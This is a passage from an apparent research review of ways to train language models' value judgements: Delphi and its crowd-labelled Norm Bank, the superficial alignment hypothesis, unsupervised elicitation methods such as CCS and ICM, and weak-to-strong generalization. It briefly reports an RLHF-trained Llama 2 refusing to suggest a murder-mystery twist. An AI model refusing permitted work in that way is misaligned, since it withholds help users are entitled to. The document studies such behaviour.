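Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi to make moral judgments, as described in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Its training data was the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains roughly 1.7 million crowd judgments of everyday situations. Delphi classifies helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

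On Norm Bank items not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd's judgment 92.8% of the time. Without sample questions in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 60.2%, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. Adding sample questions raised GPT-3 to 82.8%, closing more than two-thirds of its gap to Delphi without any training. The remaining gap was ten points, though the models also differ in size and earlier training.

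The Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments, because Jiang and colleagues built it by combining four existing datasets and expanding them with templates. For example, they turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false claim that it is rude to do so, labelled that claim as one to reject, and added versions with altered grammar and punctuation. They also turned statements into questions and attached contexts to actions. The test items came from the same process, so part of Delphi's lead may reflect familiarity with the format.

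Delphi got most of its accuracy from very few labels. With 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9% accuracy. The full dataset raised this to 93.2%, cutting errors by about half. Elicitation could explain the rapid early gain, because the starting model had already learned from ordinary text and common-sense questions. The slower gain that followed looks more like the model learning what these particular annotators thought.

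Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the labels taught Delphi anything more general. They fine-tuned both Delphi and the model they had built it from on 100 examples from each part of the ETHICS benchmark. Delphi did better on each part, including justice and virtue, which were not in the Norm Bank. Since the two models differed only in the Norm Bank training, this is good evidence that the human labels helped. It doesn't show that ratings of a model's own answers would help in the same way, because the annotators had judged situations.

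Alizadeh and colleagues also found gains in a more recent study. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, post-trained Llama-3.1 models were about eight percentage points more accurate than their base versions when asked directly. Post-training uses many kinds of data, so human ratings may account for little of this gain. The study also found that fine-tuning models on human moral labels led to higher accuracy on ETHICS than putting labelled examples in the prompt. In both cases, the gold labels came from the same sort of annotators as the training labels, so some of the gains could come from mistakes that the two sets of labels share.

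### Delphi's failures

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights provides a standard that does not depend on the annotators. Jiang and colleagues devised the human-rights test that Alizadeh and colleagues later gave to base models, and counted every denial of a right as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or 0.2% when the wording was that a group *should* have the right. The base models failed on about 12% of the plain statements. This comparison favours human labels, but the models differ in too many ways for it to be conclusive.

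Delphi's answers never denied a right because of gender or sexual orientation, but they did so for about 6% of statements about socioeconomic groups, most often poor and homeless people. Its answers reflected some foreign customs, such as greeting with a kiss on the cheek in France, but described eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, particularly on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

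Human feedback then repaired some of these errors. When the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, users began posting its answers on social media almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). The public sent the demo more than four million questions. Jiang and colleagues selected about 78,000 of them, many about race, gender and other identities. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong.

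Training on these corrections reduced the human-rights errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is the project's clearest case of people correcting a model's own judgments, because the annotators saw those judgments and the test came from a charter they had not written. Some of the improvement could still come from the extra attention to identity groups, regardless of who supplied the labels.

The researchers also built a version that combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing, and looked for the most consistent judgment. It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult questions from the public demo and two points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Written rules can therefore correct some errors that crowd labels left, though the resulting verdicts match the crowd slightly less often.

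### The objection to averaging opinion

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that an average of people's judgments cannot serve as a system of ethics. Societies work out their ethics through debate, and people sometimes reject norms that most of their neighbours accept. A model trained to predict the majority's verdict cannot identify which of those norms will later look mistaken. On this view, a perfect score on the Norm Bank would show only that Delphi could imitate the people who labelled the data.

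They also question who those people were. The source datasets relied heavily on Reddit for situations, and most annotators whose backgrounds are known were white and lived in the United States. Some labels weren't moral judgments. Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy is medical advice, and its answer that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule.

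Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. Their preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), presented the 92.8% as the share of correct judgments, while the published paper describes it as agreement with crowdworkers. They say Delphi isn't ready to guide people's decisions. They defend the approach with the philosopher John Rawls's early proposal to look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns, and the version of Delphi with written rules is a first attempt at this.

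Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes opinion. A user who asks whether an action is wrong and is told "it's wrong" has received a verdict, whatever the developers intended. A model that returns one answer also has to drop the minority view, whereas a survey can show that opinion is divided. The problem extends beyond Delphi. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether a model matches human judgments on selected scenarios.

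This objection weakens the claim that Delphi became morally better, but does not refute other results. The Norm Bank labels still made Delphi much better at predicting what a certain group of Americans would say. Delphi also improved on the human-rights test, a standard that many critics of crowd opinion would accept.

### How few words change

Another objection is that feedback improved the models without teaching them anything. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. They had fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and obtained a capable assistant.

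Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the words that models produce. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that came next. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank" and "However", and words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry". Facts in the answers usually appeared at positions where the two models agreed.

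A small share of changed tokens can still make a large difference. In a 200-token answer, 5–7% is 10 to 14 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the model helps with a crime or refuses. A single word can also change a moral verdict. The test doesn't show how large these effects are, because the base model always continues from the post-trained model's own words. If the answer has already begun "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model that would have complied will probably continue with a refusal.

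Style can also affect accuracy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model whose answers were often direct but sometimes wrong. When the researchers added only the superficial part of the post-training changes, the model began its answers with phrases such as "To find", worked through the steps and was right more often. A rater who prefers orderly answers could therefore improve a model's reasoning without knowing the solution.

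### What a prompt can reproduce

If post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, a good prompt should do much the same. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 670 words, with general instructions and three sample exchanges. One exchange showed how to reply to someone who asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. GPT-4 then rated answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 malicious ones.

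| Model and method | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, request only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B base, three styled examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B after RLHF | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B base, request only | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B base, three styled examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
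| Llama-2-70B after RLHF | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

With the styled examples, the larger base model scored higher than its RLHF version on every measure except safety, where it scored almost as high. But the AI judges may have favoured its answers, because Lin and colleagues modelled the examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the same family of models gave the scores. People agreed with the AI judgments in 87.8% of a sample of paired comparisons, but that doesn't show that either checked the facts.

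Human feedback also influenced the prompt. Lin and colleagues took the general instructions from the chat version of Llama 2 and copied ChatGPT's frequent use of lists, which they suggest came from human ratings. Their experiment shows that three examples can replace a large training run once someone knows what good answers look like, but not that anyone would have found those examples without models that people had already rated.

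The objection is stronger for some faults than for others. A prompt can largely make a base model follow a request, at least in a single exchange. Contractors also preferred the small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which suggests that GPT-3's main problem was not a lack of knowledge. But feedback added something, since the contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on more models and found that base models using it did worse than the official post-trained versions in all but two cases. The base models did much worse on a user's second message, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation.

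Judging by the safety scores, refusing dangerous requests also seems to need little training. But people still have to decide what a model should refuse and convey that through ratings or a sample answer. Training on ratings can even lead a model to refuse harmless requests. For example, the RLHF version of the larger Llama 2 refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Base models appear to have much of the knowledge they need to reject popular falsehoods. Alizadeh and colleagues note that ICM, which uses no human labels, has performed as well on TruthfulQA as training on correct answers. Yet GPT-3 kept stating falsehoods even when a prompt told it to decline if unsure. Feedback probably did more to change how often the model used its knowledge than to add to that knowledge. SFT can also make a model less likely to use what it knows. With Lin and colleagues' prompt, the Mistral base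 model correctly said that Facebook had changed its company name, while the SFT version denied it.

The case that training teaches a model something new is stronger where performance keeps rising with more data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which a model's style stopped improving after about 100 examples, but its reasoning kept improving with more. Lin and colleagues themselves say that coding, mathematics and interactive tasks may still require training. These results concern skills with checkable answers, and the training data for such skills need not come from human raters.

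*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a way to make the dispute more precise by measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. In the two model families it examines, post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for the same strong performance. A base model can thus have an ability that is too hard to reach for practical use, and feedback that brings it out is then a real improvement for the user.

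Delphi's last ten points are the part of its score most likely to have required information from people. GPT-3 reached 82.8% with examples in the prompt, and Alizadeh and colleagues' base models reached a similar level without human labels on that study's own sample. Pretraining text can show that stealing is wrong, but it contains much less evidence about how a particular group of annotators would label a late-night phone call or a bright orange shirt at a funeral.

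## Experiments that replace human labels with the model's own

Researchers can measure what human labels add by training one copy of a base model on human labels and another on labels the base model produced. If the second copy's value judgments are as good as the first's, the human labels added little to what the model had learned in pretraining. If they are better, the human labels kept the first copy from making judgments as good as it could have.

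### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

Early attempts to do without labels looked for truth in a model's internal activity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activity at the end of each version. They subtract the average activity of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two. A small classifier then gives a probability $p^+$ that the "yes" version is true and $p^-$ that the "no" version is. Training minimizes the average of

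$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second stops the classifier from giving everything a probability of 0.5, since a pair of 0.5s adds 0.25 to the loss, while 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

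Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many things besides truth pass this test. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a company, a classifier can set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 when the property is present, and reverse them when it is absent. Its loss is then zero, although it ignores whether the answers are true. The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see what training finds. It tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity.

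A talk about this work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes a prompt that mentions Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the classifiers learned the feature that matched Alice's answers instead of the truth. A model trained on human text can predict what many kinds of people would say, and each of those people may be consistent.

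### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen and colleagues designed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to avoid this problem by adding a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. The method starts with a list of unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", and looks for a set of true-or-false labels. To test a set, it takes each statement $x_i$ in turn, puts all the others in the prompt with their labels, and reads the probability that the base model gives to the label $y_i$. The sum of the logarithms measures mutual predictability:

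$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is the whole labelled set. The score to maximize is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple ones. If A is better than B, then B is not better than A, and two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

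Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing the job. The four statements can be labeled in 16 ways, and only four of them avoid contradictions. The table shows three of those four and one labeling that contradicts itself. The probabilities are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

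| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first two rows are equally consistent because the second reverses every label in the first. The first scores higher because the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" usually means, so a prompt that calls honesty harmless makes it more likely to call correct code harmless too. The last row has the highest mutual predictability because a model that has seen "true" three times tends to predict it again. Only the penalty for contradictions rules that row out.

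In practice the penalty is not enough. Wen and colleagues start with an $\alpha$ of 50, and at that weight the last row of the table would score highest. They therefore also repair contradictions directly while searching for good labels. They have to search because 1,000 statements have more than $10^{300}$ possible sets of labels, too many to score one by one.

The search begins by giving random labels to a few statements, typically eight. It then picks another statement, usually one that could contradict an already labelled one, and gives it the label that is most probable under the base model. If this creates a contradiction, the search compares the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose the search randomly labelled "5 + 5 = 8" true, and the new statement is "5 + 5 = 10". It can label the new statement false, or label it true and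 change the old label to false. The second option fits better with other correct sums, so the search chooses it and corrects the early mistake.

The search always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. It therefore keeps a one-point drop about 90% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time once $T$ reaches 1. Keeping some of these worse changes early on helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. In one test, Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

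After the search, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the labels or put them in its prompt, as they would with human labels.

### How the labels compare with people's

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on about 2,000 to 2,600 statements per task and tested them on new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments after training on each source of labels, with CCS for comparison. The task in the last row is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote.

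| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels in the dataset | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (gold) | 77.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 81.9 | 92.0 (gold) | 90.9 |
| Helpful and harmless answers (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (crowd) | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 80.5 (gold) | 79.7 |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels were nearly as useful as correct ones. On Alpaca, the only one of the four tasks where the training labels in the table are ordinary human ratings, ICM did better by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The margins of 0.6 and 0.7 points that Wen and colleagues report reflect variation between training runs. The limited number of test items adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty to each score, so the lead is less secure than those margins suggest.

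The crowd labels improved the model's judgments, though slightly less than the model's own labels did. The base model was right on about half of the Alpaca comparisons when asked directly, and the crowd labels raised that to 65.5%.

In the author-gender task, five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, identified the man's post in only 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model reached about 80% with ICM. When Wen and colleagues put 48 human-labelled examples in the prompt, the model did much worse than with its own labels. Only 53.8% of those human labels were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

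Shrivastava and colleagues later found that the base model scored about 75% on this task without any labels, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported, possibly because the prompts differed. If that figure is right, ICM had little left to elicit, and the human labels probably corrupted a judgment the model could already express. But guessing who wrote a blog post is not a value judgment, and few developers would ask raters to label something they judge so badly.

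The mistakes in ICM's labels do less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly distributed errors, and models prompted with these did substantially worse. Random errors can disrupt judgments the model had right, whereas its own errors are mostly ones it would make anyway. This also limits ICM's ability to correct a model, because training a base model on its own labels will preserve or strengthen any misconception that fits well with the rest of what it has learned.

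### Two versions of the assistant experiment

A reward model also judges answers, so ICM can supply the labels for training an assistant. Wen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in the first version of their paper. In the current version, they replaced that experiment with one on the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
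| Base model of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes of reinforcement learning | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| ICM reward model against one trained on human labels | better (75.0% against 72.2%) | worse on average |
| ICM assistant against one trained on human labels | won 60% of comparisons | equal on average, better on chat and safety, worse on mathematics and code |

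Wen and colleagues originally wrote that both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts, but in the current abstract they write that the assistant only matches its counterpart on average. In the first experiment, the ICM-based assistant won 60% of its comparisons against the human-supervised assistant. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data, won 92% against the same human-supervised assistant.

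The original ICM can't handle long conversations because it has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt. For Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues therefore divided the comparisons into groups, fine-tuned a model on all but one group, used that model to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. When two labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was more confident about.

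Results in an appendix to the current version of the paper suggest that human labels can add more when there are enough of them and the model is strong. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM labels were slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels were better on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored near chance on two difficult tests, one in mathematics, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues think the human labels for mathematics and code were of higher quality. They still expect the model's own labels to work better once models surpass people across these tasks. Two models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

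Both experiments used another Claude model's production reward model to judge the assistants' answers. Anthropic probably trained those judges partly on human ratings. If so, the equal scores show that the assistant trained without human labels scores as well as the other with such a judge, but not which assistant flatters less. The assistant trained with ICM also learned faster during reinforcement learning, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat, but a reward that is easier to learn doesn't necessarily lead to better answers.

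People also helped shape the assistant trained without human labels. They chose the conversations and wrote the statement the model had to judge, that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the first version, that the algorithm gives limited control over the resulting model and that people must still supply a task description or a set of written principles.

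### Moral judgments without moral labels

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions with four base models (Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B). They used 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, a collection of crowd judgments used to train Delphi. One item was the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM was at least 81% accurate, better than post-trained versions of the same models, even when their prompts included many labelled examples. For three of the four base models, fine-tuning on the model's own labels led to slightly higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human labels.

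In the last comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues started from post-trained chat models for the runs with human labels and from base models for the runs with ICM labels. Some of the difference could therefore come from the earlier post-training instead of the labels.

They also tested 1,024 items from each of four parts of the ETHICS benchmark. In the commonsense part, the model judges whether an action was clearly wrong, for example feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. The deontology part asks whether an excuse is reasonable, and the justice part whether someone deserves what they claim. The utilitarian part asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. For Llama-3.1-8B, ICM raised accuracy as follows:

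| Part of ETHICS | Base model, asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology and justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian | 52% | 60% |

The other models showed the same pattern. Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense items but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 76% to 82% on utilitarian items. ICM's labels also scored lower on ETHICS than models fine-tuned on human labels, though training further on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts of ETHICS.

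Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but their sample item suggests another reason. Annotators had to choose the more pleasant of two afternoons of hide and seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggled whenever the writer caught him and one that tired him out enough to nap without whining. A thoughtful person could choose either. If many items are like this, the model may have failed more at predicting the annotators' tastes than at recognizing moral considerations.

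The largest reported improvement was a reduction in bias. On the statements about human rights, the share of labels denying a group's right was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 11.97% for the base models and 9.85% for the chat models. Errors fell by more than 60% for statements about race, appearance, continent of origin and socioeconomic status, and least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

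However, every statement in this test affirms a right, so a method that answered "true" every time would make no errors. Mutual predictability favours such uniform labels. Wen and colleagues found on Alpaca that without the check for contradictions, ICM almost always ended up giving every item the same label. The statements about rights don't contradict one another, so the check can do little to prevent this. The improvement may therefore come partly from a tendency towards uniform labels, and a fairer test would include false statements that deny people's rights. ICM could also have reduced errors by applying one reading of "have the right" to all the statements, which would make the labels more consistent but would not show less prejudice. Delphi, which was trained on human labels, made errors on only 1.3% of the same kind of statements, although it is a different model.

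### Human judgments in the answer key

When an experiment reports that a model's labels beat people's labels, other people usually decided which labels were right. Alpaca's gold labels are majority votes, while its training labels are single votes. The result therefore shows only that the model's labels led to better predictions of the majority choice of four people than single votes did, not that the model judges helpfulness better than people do.

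This objection has less force for arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on opinion, but it applies fully to the Norm Bank and ETHICS. A base model that reaches 96% on commonsense items can predict the annotators' consensus from its pretraining text. If the annotators share a prejudice with the people who wrote that text, both the model's label and the gold label will reflect it, and the model's label will be scored as correct.

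The benchmark answers may also have been in the pretraining text. Wen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The base models scored close to chance when asked directly (48% on arithmetic, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA), the researchers had changed the format of two of the tests, and Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining did not include the conversations used for the assistant. The low scores are weak evidence, because a prompt that fails to bring out what a model has learned would also fail to bring out memorized answers. The risk may be greater for ETHICS, because its longer commonsense items come from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, and the pretraining text could have included those votes.

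On TruthfulQA, the method also used the gold labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, its consistency check required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels matched and different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and four of the suggested answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same gold label. The search therefore had to label all four true or all four false, so a model that labels London correctly also gets Saint Petersburg right without having to judge it. Because of this leak, the 90.9% was not achieved entirely without labels, though it probably explains only part of the figure, since Wen and colleagues saw only moderately worse results on this test when they removed the check.

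ICM also can't discover a preference that the model has no way to predict, such as the invented rater's liking for poems that mention the sun. It failed that test even with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It can still produce consistent labels in such a case, because the model has its own concept of a good poem. A high score shows that the labels fit one concept, but someone has to check whether it is the intended one.

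### Simpler methods and more labels

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter by using its components to build methods that need less computation. The most useful was bootstrapping, in which they asked the base model about some statements, put its answers into the prompt as examples, asked about more statements, and repeated the process. They combined this with the check for contradictions and measured how much of the accuracy gap between bare questions and correct labels the combination closed. For example, if bare questions led to 50% accuracy and correct labels to 80%, a method that reached 77% would have closed 90% of the gap.

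By this measure, the combined method closed 83–100% of the gap with the labels in prompts and 91–99% with fine-tuning on them. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of a prompt with human labels. Random labels were not enough on arithmetic, where the model scored about 61% with them and about 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping made up most of that difference, but only after two rounds. The long search for mutually predictable labels therefore seems largely unnecessary on these tests, though bootstrapping may indirectly achieve much the same thing.

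They could not reproduce ICM's own labels. When they used the official code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached 65% and then fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the right answers, which the method is meant to do without. Other researchers told them of similar trouble, although one of the original researchers had earlier replicated the findings on another model with separate code. The exact figures for ICM are therefore uncertain, but the broader finding still holds because simpler methods reach similar accuracy.

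The amount of data matters more for the comparison with human raters. On Alpaca and the arithmetic dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues saw a ten-point gain with about 30,000 correct labels instead of 2,000. Alpaca's labels come from people, so the gain there is from human ratings, and it is about four times ICM's lead over 2,000 human labels. On the larger sets, some of the simple label-free methods fell to 50–55% accuracy as the model trained repeatedly on its own mistakes. The two studies used different prompts, and nobody has tested ICM on the larger sets, but the result fits the theory of random error.

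### When something stands out more than the truth

Shrivastava and colleagues warned that all these methods might fail where people hold a false belief that is consistent and prominent in the training text. They announced a further study on harder datasets, and it appeared in February 2026 as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. It uses bootstrapping instead of ICM, along with CCS and several related methods.

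In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem. The researchers added a line giving a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. The methods did worst with the professor's answer, and Yao and colleagues found that base models also follow opinions from people with authority.

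A second test used public statements by politicians and others, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exception was a method that combined many directions in the model's activity. The wording of the question made little difference, although it is the main way to tell a model which judgment to make when there are no labels.

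The third test concerns values most directly. The researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims on which people disagree, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and give the political claims scores near the middle. To measure this, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

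where $G$ stands for the scores of the arithmetic solutions, $P$ for those of the political claims, and $\mu$ for the average of each. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the arithmetic average. Every method that lacked labels for these questions stayed below 60%, even when it separated right from wrong sums well.

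Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to a summary in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a Llama base model that had received no ratings, so raters of its answers can't have caused the lean. Some of the political leaning that researchers have measured in finished assistants could likewise have begun in pretraining. But bootstrapping exaggerates the model's initial tendencies, because each round's answers become the examples for the next. Even a slight initial lean could end with every liberal answer marked correct, so the result doesn't show how strong the lean was in the base model.

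These tests are harder than the earlier ones but still don't include the case Shrivastava and colleagues described, a false belief that most people share. The professor's answers were random, and political leaning is a distraction from the facts more than a mistake about them. A direct test would use questions on which experts have good evidence against a popular view, and compare a model's own labels with labels from the public and from those experts. The study also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and the model had to answer without reasoning first.

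The researchers got good results on the political claims when they trained a classifier with labels for both kinds of question. It learned from correct answers for the arithmetic, and it learned to give each political claim a score of 0.5. The labels didn't have to settle any political dispute to supply the distinction missing from the model's own labels, between questions with a right answer and questions on which people reasonably disagree.

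## Experiments that combine human and model judgment

Developers can combine human labels with a model's own. They can pay for a limited number of human labels, use them where the model's judgment is weakest, and have models check or extend them. Whether this improves a model depends partly on how the model responds to labels that are worse than its own judgment.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

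In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model in place of a human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family.

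Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy. The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. In an invented example, the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student on 75 and the ceiling model on 90. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%.

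The student in this example might be right on 58 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers and on 17 of its 40 mistakes. It would then have copied the other 23 mistakes and would agree with the supervisor on 81 questions, while a student that made no mistakes would agree on only 60. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that the students had copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

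| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of the most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
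| Preference data for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 10–20 points higher |

On the language tasks, the most useful change was adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. This term made the student copy fewer errors from the labels.

The measure compares the student with its supervisor, but not with how the student would have judged without any labels. If a good prompt could have got 80 right answers from the large model in the example, the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy by five points, even though the share recovered was still 50%. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was often about as effective as fine-tuning on correct labels across seven language tasks.

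Longer training on weak labels can also make the student worse. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too long, on theoretical grounds, and finds that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student's.

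### Why preference data did worse

Burns and colleagues leave the poor result on preference data an open question. Random errors in the test labels can't explain it, because they pull all three accuracies towards 50% by the same factor. If 20% of the test labels in the example flipped at random, the measured accuracies would be 56%, 65% and 74%, and the share recovered would still be 50%.

A more likely explanation is that the student lacked a readily available representation of what ChatGPT's raters wanted. When the researchers first trained it on the conversations and candidate answers, without the raters' choices, it recovered more of the gap. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the additional data alone does not explain the gain. However, people or stronger models had written some of the answers, which may have unfairly helped the student.

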